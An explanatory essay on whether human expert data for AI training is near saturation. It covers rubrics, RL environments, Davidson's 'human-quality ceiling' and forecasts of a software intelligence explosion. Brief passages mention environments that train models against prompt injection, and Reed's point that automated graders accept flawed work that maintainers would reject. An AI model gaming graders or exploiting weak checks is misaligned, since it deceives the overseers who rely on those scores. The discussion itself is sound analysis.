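# Is human expertise nearly used up as AI training data, and what is left to scale?

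## What expert data is and what saturation could mean

Expert data is training material that people with professional or scholarly skill make for AI models. Doctors, lawyers, bankers, mathematicians and engineers write worked examples and grading criteria, compare a model's answers, and build practice tasks. Many work as hourly contractors for data companies, which sell the results to AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One of these companies, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

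Some analysts think this source of progress is close to its limit. People usually call this limit saturation, the point at which more of an input stops helping, but they use the word for at least three largely unrelated claims. Knowing how an expert's skill gets into a model helps to tell these claims apart.

### How expertise gets into a model

Developers begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, describes training on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Textbooks, journal articles, court judgments and answers on professional forums are the kind of text that developers collect, so a model learns from a good deal of published expertise before anyone pays experts for data.

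One example of expert work is the due-diligence memo, in which a buyer's lawyers set out the legal risks in a company the buyer wants to acquire. If the company's supply contract with its biggest customer lets the customer leave when the company changes hands, a competent lawyer finds that clause, works out how much revenue depends on it and advises the buyer to get the customer's consent before closing. The web covers this skill only in pieces, through law-firm guides, checklists, textbook chapters and perhaps the odd real memo filed as an exhibit in a lawsuit. Most real memos are confidential, and even a public one leaves out the reading that led to it. A model can learn the vocabulary and structure of a memo from such text, but it gets much less practice at finding the relevant clause among two thousand documents.

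Paid experts contribute mainly during post-training, the stage after pre-training. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The lawyer receives a request and a set of contracts, then writes the memo she would send to a client. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, describes such examples as complete, production-quality responses, including legal analyses and financial models. Fine-tuning doesn't require a grader, but a full memo takes hours to write, and a model that imitates it will also copy the lawyer's omissions.

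Preference data takes less work for the lawyer to produce. She reads two drafts by the model and picks the better one. Draft A mentions clause 14 on page nine, while draft B opens with it but leaves out a minor lease. She picks B. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer an expert would prefer. In the standard version, the reward model gives each draft a number, r, and estimates the probability that the expert prefers B to A as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)). The probability is one half when the numbers are equal and approaches one as B's number rises further above A's. Training adjusts the numbers until the probabilities fit the experts' choices.

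Developers can then use the reward model's numbers as scores in reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model makes attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Preference data is limited because each comparison carries little information. The lawyer's comparison records the choice of B but not the reasons for it, so the reward model has to infer them.

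In a rubric, the expert writes those reasons down as a list of criteria for scoring an answer. For the memo, the lawyer might give five points for finding the clause, three for the share of revenue at risk, three for the advice on consent and one for citing the clause correctly. A draft that only finds and correctly cites the clause earns six points out of twelve. Kim considers this partial credit a main advantage of rubrics. Real rubrics are longer. Those in the first version of APEX, Mercor's test of AI on professional tasks, averaged 29 criteria per task. Contractors can apply the criteria by hand, as Fortune (2026) describes for financial memos and legal briefs. A language model can also apply them, so a rubric that one lawyer writes in an afternoon can be used to score thousands of attempts. An answer earns no points for anything the lawyer left off the rubric, however much a client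 would value it.

The most elaborate form of expert data is the RL environment, a simulated workplace or problem with tools, a task and a grader, in which a model practises. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They define an environment as the set of actions open to the model plus the surroundings that determine what each action does, and a task as a prompt and a grader. Their examples include fixing a bug in a code repository, looking up growth rates in a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, and building a pivot table in an imitation of Excel.

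For the due-diligence lawyer, the environment would be a fictional case file. She and her colleagues would invent the company, fill a folder with two thousand contracts, leases and emails, hide clause 14 among them, and give the model a search tool and a word processor. This time the model has to do the reading. Each complete attempt at the task is called a rollout. A program can check whether the model's figure for the revenue at risk is correct, so that part of the result allows a verifiable reward, a score computed without a person judging each attempt. Judging whether the advice is sound still takes a rubric or a human reader.

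Contractors already build files like this in fields far from corporate law. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes the evening work of Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida. Her team at Mercor writes tasks about fictional children. For example, the model must draft the social history of a pupil who needs special support. The file contains notes from interviews with the parents and the pupil, school records and a medical report. A separate team reviews the model's answers.

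In practice the forms overlap. A successful rollout can become a worked example for fine-tuning, and Barber and Denain found that the companies selling environments do not always know how their customers use them. Fine-tuning tends to be more practical when good attempts are easy to produce and a reliable grader is hard to build.

### From crowd workers to credentialed experts

For years the human contribution to training data was mostly cheap piecework, such as drawing boxes around motorcycles in photographs. Companies sent this work to low-wage labour markets, often in Africa, according to LIRNEasia (2025), a policy research organisation in Asia. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) recall in *Sweatshop data is over* that it paid a few dollars an hour. They argue that such data was good enough while models were learning the basics, but that harder skills, such as running a large software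 project, require specialists who work on the training material full time. The three run Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. Sources with less of a commercial interest also support their account of the shift. Rutgers University, presenting research by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol on the data companies, says the leading AI developers buy complex demonstrations of work in science, law, medicine and academic research.

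OpenAI has reportedly used former investment bankers to teach its models entry-level Wall Street work and Juilliard students to teach them composition (Axios, *New gig alert*, 2025). The change extends beyond American companies. ByteDance's data platform, Xpert, has about 3,000 selected experts in finance, law, healthcare, education and other fields, according to *Xpertbench* (2026).

Lower-paid data work still exists. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, citing pay data compiled by Mercor, gives rates of $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, so most participants there are not experts.

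The word "expert" covers a wide range of experience. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on realistic professional tasks, required its experts to have at least four years in their occupation, and they averaged 14. It also screened candidates with a video interview, a background check and a quiz. ByteDance's 3,000 experts include people with master's degrees and doctorates from leading Chinese universities, as well as professionals with two to ten years of practice. A claim that models have caught up with experts could therefore be true for a recent graduate but not for a partner with 25 years of experience making deals.

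### Three claims under one word

A claim that expertise is nearly saturated may be about supply, performance or returns. To distinguish these for a given occupation, let n be the hours of expert work used to train a model, and N the total hours that developers could realistically obtain. Let P(n) be the model's score on that occupation's work, and H the score of the experts who teach the model.

- Supply is saturated when N − n is small: little expert-level material is left to collect.
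- Performance is saturated when P(n) is at least H: the model already does the work as well as its teachers.
- Returns are saturated when P(n + 1) − P(n) is close to zero: the next hour of expert time adds little.

Evidence for one kind of saturation is often presented as evidence for another. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes AI developers exhausting public data and turning to private sources, in deals that reach hundreds of millions of dollars. That concerns the supply of published material and leaves open how much experts could still write if someone paid them. People in the trade disagree about what makes it hard to get more from experts. Dagens PS reports that Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, puts demand at three to four times what his company can deliver, though he has an obvious interest in making experts look scarce. One founder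 of an environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Both are describing trouble with hiring or organising people, which is different from experts having nothing left to teach.

How AI systems compare with experts depends heavily on the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, says leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised evaluations in a range of professional and scientific subjects. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on such tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice. For example, a model can outscore lawyers on exam questions about change-of-control clauses and still miss one in a folder of contracts.

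The return on an hour of expert work depends heavily on how the expert uses it. Barber and Denain explain that if every rollout on a task gets the same score, whether all pass or all fail, RL has no better attempt to reinforce and the model learns nothing from the task. A brilliant lawyer who spends a week writing cases that the model always solves therefore adds nothing to its RL training, but may add a great deal by writing cases that it solves once in twenty attempts. Low returns can therefore result from badly chosen tasks, and an average over a whole project won't show whether they do.

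An invented occupation, the tide-mill assessor, illustrates how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. These assessors inspect old tide-powered mills and report whether the machinery can safely run again.

Suppose only twelve assessors exist. A developer has hired all twelve, and they have written up every inspection they can remember, four hundred reports in total. A model trained on these reports finds half the faults an assessor would, and its score was still rising when the reports ran out. Supply is saturated in this case, but performance and returns are far from saturated.

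Suppose instead that there are five thousand assessors and the developer has hired fifty. The model finds as many faults as a typical assessor does. But assessors miss different faults (one is weak on sluice gates, another on gearing), so a model that learns from many of them can catch faults that any single assessor would miss, and each new recruit still raises its score. Performance is saturated in the sense that the model has reached its teachers' level, but there is plenty of expert data left to collect and it is still worth collecting.

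Suppose instead that there are still five thousand assessors but the model is worse. It finds 60% of the faults where an assessor finds 90%, and training on the last thousand reports made no measurable difference, because assessors listen to the wheel as it turns and nobody writes down what they hear. Returns from written reports are saturated, even though the developer has approached hardly any of the assessors and the model is clearly worse than they are. Spending more on reports would be a waste, but spending on sound recordings might improve the model.

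### Quantity, quality and coverage

The missing recordings are one kind of data shortage. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses Herbie Bradley's division of data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage in its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

A shortage of quantity means that a developer needs more of the same data, such as more Wikipedia text or more coding environments at the present level of difficulty. A shortage of quality means that the developer needs better examples of skills the data already includes, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems. Forethought calls the best data that developers can readily get from human experts, or from things humans have built, the "human-quality ceiling". A shortage of coverage means that the data does not yet contain certain knowledge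 or skills. Forethought's examples include how to operate factory machines and a step-by-step record of someone building a financial model in Excel, where the earlier data held only finished spreadsheets.

For the due-diligence memo, another hundred memos by the same mid-level lawyers would add quantity, and memos by the best deal lawyer in the city would add quality. A recording of a lawyer working through the folder, showing which files she opened, which she skipped and what made her go back to clause 14, would add coverage. The tide-mill assessors' reports had stopped helping because they added quantity when the model lacked coverage. A plateau on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence about the others, and anyone who reports a plateau should specify what the experts were producing.

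Gaps in coverage are also the easiest shortage to overlook, because developers have no score for work that nobody has tested. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how much untested work there might be. Mercor matched 29 public AI tests to the 923 occupations in a standard American classification and found only 208 with a task that at least five test questions address. Five of seven legal occupations met that threshold, compared with 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The map counts tests and leaves out private training data, so developers may well have material for occupations that look empty on it. Mercor also makes its money by filling such gaps.

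## The view that expert-quality data is near its ceiling

The idea of a human-quality ceiling comes from Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought who wrote its September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks. He asked whether a lack of data could stop a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the algorithms behind their successors, which then do the research faster still, all without extra chips. He found no data problem that he thinks would stop it, but two that he expects to slow it. One is that developers have improved their data mainly by bringing it closer to the best human work, and they are running out of room to do that. Davidson discusses the same question in Forethought's November 2026 podcast episode, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*.

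### Working up to the ceiling

Developers have raised the quality of their data by filtering out poor material, producing more material like the good material, and paying increasingly skilled people. Suppose a developer has three legal memos that score 40, 60 and 90 out of 100. Throwing away the worst raises the average from 63 to 75, and throwing away the next raises it to 90, which is as far as filtering can go. The developer can then hire a better lawyer, who writes a memo that scores 95. Once it has hired the best lawyer there is, further improvement requires somebody to work out what a better memo would look like.

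Davidson's examples of work near the ceiling all draw on skill that already exists. OpenAI had former bankers build financial models, reportedly hiring more than 100 at about $150 an hour. Mechanize creates environments in which the model has to rebuild real software that people have already built. In Forethought's terms, developers are extracting quality that is "already latent in the world".

This matters for forecasts because researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same ability. Davidson thinks better data may account for a large part of that reduction. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, also credits recent progress mainly to more and better data. If they're right, a forecast that extends the past rate of progress assumes a continuing supply of better human data.

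The evidence that the field is already close to the ceiling is fairly thin. Davidson points to the shift towards credentialed experts and the money involved, including Mercor's reported annualised gross revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026. But in a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought warns that such revenue greatly overstates the expert labour reaching the most advanced models, since it includes the platforms' margins, work by non-experts and sales to other customers. The hiring of former bankers also shows that developers pay for competent professionals, but not that they have the best work those professions can produce.

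The ceiling is also hard to locate. Davidson calls it "a very vague concept" and says it is unclear how much work can go into getting data from an expert before the data stops counting as readily available. A memo that one partner writes in an afternoon surely counts. Three partners could argue over the same memo for a month and produce a better version, at perhaps fifty times the cost. Whether the better version counts depends on what "readily" means, so the ceiling probably rises somewhat with the budget.

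Data quality can be slow to approach its ceiling when few people can produce the best work. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in material the model reads. McIntyre told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that this work needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and that there are few top ones to hire. Trying to go too fast, he said, just produces "slop". This shortage of specialists would exist even if the ceiling were far off.

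### Making better data from nothing

Once a model reaches the ceiling of expert-quality data, people can't give it better examples, so an AI system has to produce them. Davidson mentions iterated distillation and amplification as one method. A model that normally drafts a memo in a minute instead spends an hour on it, checking clauses and rewriting weak passages. Developers then train a successor to produce a memo of that quality in a minute. The successor spends an hour improving on that, and the cycle repeats. Each round takes computing power that the developer could have used elsewhere. Human experts' demonstrations don't need this process today because the experts are already better than the model.

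RL environments pose a similar problem. A developer can copy an existing accounting program and ask the model to rebuild it. But to teach a model to write better accounting software than anyone has written, the developer needs a task and a grader for a program that doesn't exist.

Davidson expects both methods to work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Experts already build some environments around tasks they can check but can't do themselves, and a successful attempt at such a task is data above the ceiling. The ceiling is therefore the point where better data starts to cost more, not a limit on what a model can learn. Davidson expects a one-time slowdown in progress when AI development passes it.

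### The constant-handicap argument

Davidson argues that losing human help is a one-time setback because it makes every later step harder by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would have taken four months to go from human level to somewhat above it and one more month to reach superintelligence. Without human help, those steps take six months and one and a half months, so both are slower, but the second is still much shorter than the first.

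Suppose successive improvements of equal size would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each two-thirds as long as the one before. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months. Each is still two-thirds as long as the one before, so progress still accelerates, but from a slower start.

The result depends on the handicap staying at 50%. If it compounds instead, the steps take 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times as long as they would have without it. The speed gained from each step then exactly offsets the added difficulty of the next, so every step takes 18 months and there is no acceleration. The table also includes a milder case, in which the multiplier starts at 1.5 and grows by a fifth at each step. All the numbers are invented.

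| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total if the steps continue without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 36 months |
| Constant (1.5 times) | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months | 54 months |
| Growing by a fifth each step | 18 months | 14.4 months | 11.5 months | 90 months |
| Compounding (1.5, 2.25, 3.4 times) | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | No limit |

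More generally, let q be the length of each step relative to the one before, without any handicap, and let h be the factor by which the handicap grows from step to step. Progress accelerates as long as q × h is below one. If q is two-thirds, h has to stay below 1.5. In Davidson's example q is a quarter, so the handicap would have to quadruple between steps to cancel the acceleration. A growing handicap therefore matters less to someone who already expected a very steep explosion than to someone who expected a gentle one.

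If the handicap grows by a fifth at each step, progress still accelerates, but the total delay passes a factor of two at the sixth step. A forecast of a short delay can therefore be wrong even if progress keeps accelerating.

### Whether the handicap would stay constant

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the outcome in many models of the explosion depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. If inputs grow by 50% a year and efficiency by 100%, r is 2. When r is above 1, AI research feeds on itself and accelerates, and when r is below 1, it fizzles out. A compounding handicap lowers r, to exactly 1 in the invented example, while a constant handicap doesn't change it. The dispute is therefore about whether passing the ceiling causes a one-off loss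 or permanently worsens the returns to research.

Davidson argues that passing the ceiling makes improvement harder only once, because better human data is equally absent at every step above it. He also considers a model in which improvement gets gradually harder as data nears the ceiling. Past progress would then already reflect that growing difficulty, and the growth would end once the ceiling was passed, so progress would accelerate more than forecasters expect. He leans towards the sudden change, because extracting existing skill seems to him a different kind of work from constructing new data. Neither model covers the possibility that the difficulty keeps growing with distance above the ceiling.

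That growth would most likely come from checking. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated researchers can't judge success on tasks they don't yet understand. He cites SWE-bench, a test of software repair on which the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automated graders accept. If each generation of AI writes and grades the training tasks for the next, such mistakes could build up. Reed is mainly concerned with work outside AI research, such as designing drones or running a large company. But AI research also includes decisions that nobody can check quickly, such as which of five experiments deserves six weeks of computing time.

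Other parts of AI research have checks that don't get harder as AI systems improve. A program can time a piece of code just as easily whether a student or a superhuman system wrote it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the company's main measure of pre-training, which is how well a model predicts text kept out of its training data. Measuring this doesn't require an expert to understand how the model makes its predictions.

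Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes each new task as more expensive to solve than the last. These rising costs are weaker evidence for a compounding handicap than they seem, because forecasts based on past returns already include some of the increase. Counting it again as an effect of the ceiling would exaggerate the slowdown.

The handicap seems more likely to stay roughly constant for the parts of AI research that a machine can score, at least for the first few steps, and more likely to grow for research judgement. Even there, these arguments give no reason to think it would grow by as much as half at each step. Davidson's prediction of continued acceleration is therefore better supported than his prediction of a small delay.

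### New techniques without a literature

The second problem Davidson describes is that training data contains little about new inventions. Today's models have learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and code repositories. A model asked to fix a Transformer that won't train can draw on what thousands of people wrote about the same problem. If an AI system invents a replacement, models will at first have only one write-up and some code to learn from.

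Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". It arises because models need far more data than people to learn something new. Forethought estimates that a model learns from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. An AI workforce could therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on new ones it invents. The same would happen with new programming languages and with new ways of organising research that make existing human-built environments outdated.

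Davidson thinks it would help less than one would expect to add the AI's own write-up of its invention to the next model's training data. A few papers can't replace a varied literature that shows a technique in use, and models often learn less well from training data written by AI than from data written by people. The AI would have to generate the whole literature, with worked examples, failures and repairs, before its successors understood the technique well. Developers could avoid this work by staying with familiar methods, but they'd give up some of the most promising new ones.

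Here too Davidson expects a slowdown but not a halt, for two slightly different reasons. One possibility is that each new technique arrives without a human literature, so the handicap recurs at about the same size and the constant-handicap argument applies again. The other is that developers improve how models learn until a few documents are enough, and the handicap disappears.

The first version looks doubtful early on, because the first new technique would be used alongside familiar ones, and a model could rely on human writing for everything around it. The tenth might build on nine others that no human had written about. The handicap would grow as these techniques accumulated, then level off once human writing was of little use. How large it gets before then depends on how soon developers find methods that learn from less data.

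A reader of the newsletter edition raised the harder objection that an explosion may be unable to begin until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because good research judgement in a fast-moving field requires learning quickly from a few new results. Davidson gives a partial answer in the footnotes. Humans would keep doing the parts of research with little data while AI did the rest, and without humans the AI would rely on constant checking and very long deliberation. That makes an early start possible, but AI would still depend on people, or on expensive substitutes for them, for research judgement when the explosion began.

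### Signs of a slowdown so far

Davidson gives a reason to think the ceiling matters less than his argument suggests. Data quality has already been approaching human level in many areas, and if AI progress hasn't slowed there, which he considers plausible, the effect is probably small. He says he would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement he doesn't derive from a model.

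An earlier data limit offers a partial precedent. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine-learning conference that the pre-training era was ending because developers had run out of internet data, according to Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*. The prediction error of OpenAI's models on its main test text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the error then barely moved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. It has since dropped below 0.8. OpenAI credits the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

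On these figures, pre-training stalled for a while, and post-training kept overall progress going until pre-training recovered. Davidson likewise says that a shortage of good internet text held progress back in 2025 but RL made up for it. The parallel with expert data is only partial, because developers who ran short of web text could still turn to experts, while those who run short of better experts have only their own models.

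More recently, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress.

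That is hard to reconcile with a severe slowdown at the ceiling, but it can't rule out a moderate one. If AI assistance alone would have made progress 2.5 times as fast and scarcer human data cut that by a quarter, progress would still be about 1.9 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also points out that the estimate covers "well specified tasks". Those are the tasks for which good data is easiest to make without experts. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the reasoning about bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

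### What the estimate assumes about automated research

Davidson's factor of two applies only after AI has become very good at AI research. It applies from "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, if those researchers used no AI developed after 2020. He guesses that humans and AI together might then do ten times as much thinking as humans alone. If thinking accounts for about half of research progress and computing power for the rest, software progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.5, or roughly three. He takes this to mean that overall AI progress would be about twice as fast.

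He also assumes that research can keep accelerating while the supply of chips barely grows. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for large experiments as one of the strongest objections to this scenario. If that objection holds, the explosion may not happen, whether or not data runs short.

AI has probably not matched human experts yet. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that METR had concluded AI can't make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied.

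Davidson is less confident that data will be a minor problem before parity. He thinks shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of good research judgement, and skills trained by RL still seem to transfer poorly. Developers might have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most of the tasks in an AI laboratory, and his factor of two doesn't include the time that would take.

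## The view that most expertise has not been captured

If developers have to build data for most of the tasks in an AI laboratory, they will presumably have to do the same for hospitals, law firms and power stations. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in a June 2026 essay on sample efficiency, also released as *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that progress already works this way. He says models learn so little from each example that every narrow skill needs its own supply of expert data. On this view, the main shortage is in the range of skills the data covers, and experts have plenty left to teach because developers have collected so little of what they know.

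### Why each skill needs its own data

Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years. RL can only reinforce good attempts that a model already makes occasionally, so developers use experts' worked examples to get the model to make them. The data companies' job adverts suggest how narrow these examples are. The companies recruit people to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic due diligence for mergers, and consultants to write sample market research.

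Patel estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A common RL method then has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

He gives no source for the figure of hundreds, and job adverts show what developers buy, not the minimum they need. A developer in a hurry may well hire 300 Word specialists when 30 would be enough.

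Whether coverage is a real limit depends heavily on how many experts it requires. The American classification behind Mercor's benchmark map divides work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks, or about twenty tasks per occupation. If every task needed its own 200 experts, covering them all would take nearly 3.8 million people. If the same 200 people could cover all of an occupation's tasks, it would take about 185,000, roughly six times as many contractors as Mercor pays now. Hiring 185,000 experts would take a very large recruitment drive, but hiring 3.8 million looks prohibitive. Which figure is closer depends mostly on how much practice at one task helps with another.

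### What the web leaves out

Reed argues that for most kinds of work, the web has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. He writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that nobody publishes the steps of raising money for a start-up the way programmers publish code. He compares training on descriptions and advice to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. In his example, Anthropic's Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion but plays it rather badly. Programming is the big exception, because the text in a code repository is the work itself.

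Firms also hold a lot of expertise. The due-diligence lawyer's employer has decades of memos and a record of which warnings its clients ignored and which of those deals went wrong. A developer can hire the lawyer, but she can't bring her clients' files. So experts invent case files for RL environments, and an invented file contains only the problems its makers thought to include.

Other knowledge is hard to collect even from a willing expert because it is tacit, meaning people use it but have never written it down. The lawyer may slow down at a badly scanned lease because in her experience careless paperwork often goes with careless terms, but she might never think to put that in a rubric.

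Besiroglu and colleagues at Mechanize consider tacit knowledge and experience the current bottleneck to AI progress. They describe what an environment would have to test before a model could replace an infrastructure engineer, who keeps a company's computer systems running. The model's system would have to keep working if any one part failed, stay secure, and handle a surge in traffic. Checking only whether the code runs would test none of this, so they want full-time specialists to spend months on a single environment.

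Besiroglu and colleagues also compare two older systems. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power than GPT-3, but it could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference mainly to training data. The comparison illustrates coverage well, although the two systems also differed in design and in how they learned.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much professional work their training data covers. Mercor's map of the occupations that public tests reach is an indirect guide at best. By Mercor's count, the tests reach only 208 of 923 occupations, and it estimates that about 90% of American working hours go to tasks the tests cover little or not at all. Coverage is uneven even among office jobs. The tests reach 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only nine of 62 in education and libraries. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily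 but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

The map probably exaggerates the gaps somewhat. Mercor left out tests that the best models have already mastered, so a task can look uncovered because AI does it well. Mercor also capped the number of tests per job family, and it calls the results provisional. Even so, the map makes it hard to claim that models have caught up with experts in general, since nobody has publicly tested models in most occupations.

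### Better data or better algorithms

If coverage is the real limit, past progress should have come largely from adding data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concedes that the term is "a bit of a misnomer".

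Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model whose architecture and training set-up he describes as practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to its data being more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test. Qwen3's developers trained it on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages. Llama 2 probably still does better on text that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

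Patel adds that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, by Epoch AI's estimate. He reasons that rivals can copy a company's data by training on its model's answers, but can't copy its training tricks that way, so catching up would be harder if the tricks mattered most. But a model's answers reflect everything that went into it, including the training tricks. A rival that trains on those answers benefits from both the data and the tricks, so fast copying is weak evidence about which contributed more.

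Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence, and suggests settling the matter by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same computing power. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's website, describes a small version of this experiment. The experimenters took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. The newest data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

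That supports Millidge on data in general, at least for very small models, but it doesn't test expert data. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same crawl of the web, so they improve quality more than coverage. One exception was the Pile, which combines 22 sources including medical papers, code and legal opinions. It did much worse than an older collection of pages linked from Reddit. The likely reason is that the tests consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary web English, so training on case law did little to raise a model's score.

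Millidge also likened paying experts to spell out their reasoning to building expert systems, earlier AI programs for which people had to code specialists' rules by hand. He argues that if developers still need so much hand-made data, their models lack the core ability to learn that a human-level AI must have. This moved him "slightly" towards expecting such AI later.

The conclusion is weaker than the argument about data. A model that learns inefficiently can still learn most jobs if somebody pays for the training. Patel points out that it would make no sense to train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a developer can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of uses. Inefficient learning is a much bigger obstacle in jobs that regularly involve problems the model wasn't trained on. Patel counts software engineering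 among these jobs, and would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

### How much less data people need

Patel calculates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood. His arithmetic is right, since sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words. He says leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. A training set of 20 to 200 trillion tokens therefore contains 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood, which matches Forethought's estimate.

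The human figure is rough because, as *How Many Words Do We Know?* points out, exposure differs greatly between people who get their language from conversation, from television and from constant reading. But no plausible correction would change it by anything close to a factor of 100,000. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller ratio. It reports that children learn a language from under 100 million words and that models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. That implies training sets of at most about a trillion words, well below the ones Patel describes.

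The ratio is less useful as a guide to expert data, because the model and the person haven't learned the same things. Someone who has encountered 200 million words knows a language or two and perhaps one profession, while the model has learned dozens of languages and something of nearly every academic field. If the model knows roughly what a thousand specialists know (a guess, and the number could arguably be much lower), the gap per specialist is still large, at a factor of between a hundred and a thousand.

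Developers have also had little reason to train on less text. The BabyLM Challenge limited entrants to a small, fixed amount of data, and the winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words. The evaluations included grammar and other language tasks, which are very different from professional work. Still, the result suggests that part of the gap comes from how developers choose to train models.

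One objection is that people start with the results of evolution, so counting only what they experience in one lifetime is unfair. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a leading model. The genome actually has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, which makes his point stronger. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

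Even a small amount of inherited knowledge could still greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that fast learning depends mainly on what the learner already knows. It cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised the objects that players normally recognise in a simple platform game, such as ladders and spikes. The time players needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. The experiment can't separate inherited knowledge from knowledge learned since birth, but it does show that comparing an adult's first hour at a task with a model that starts from nothing is misleading.

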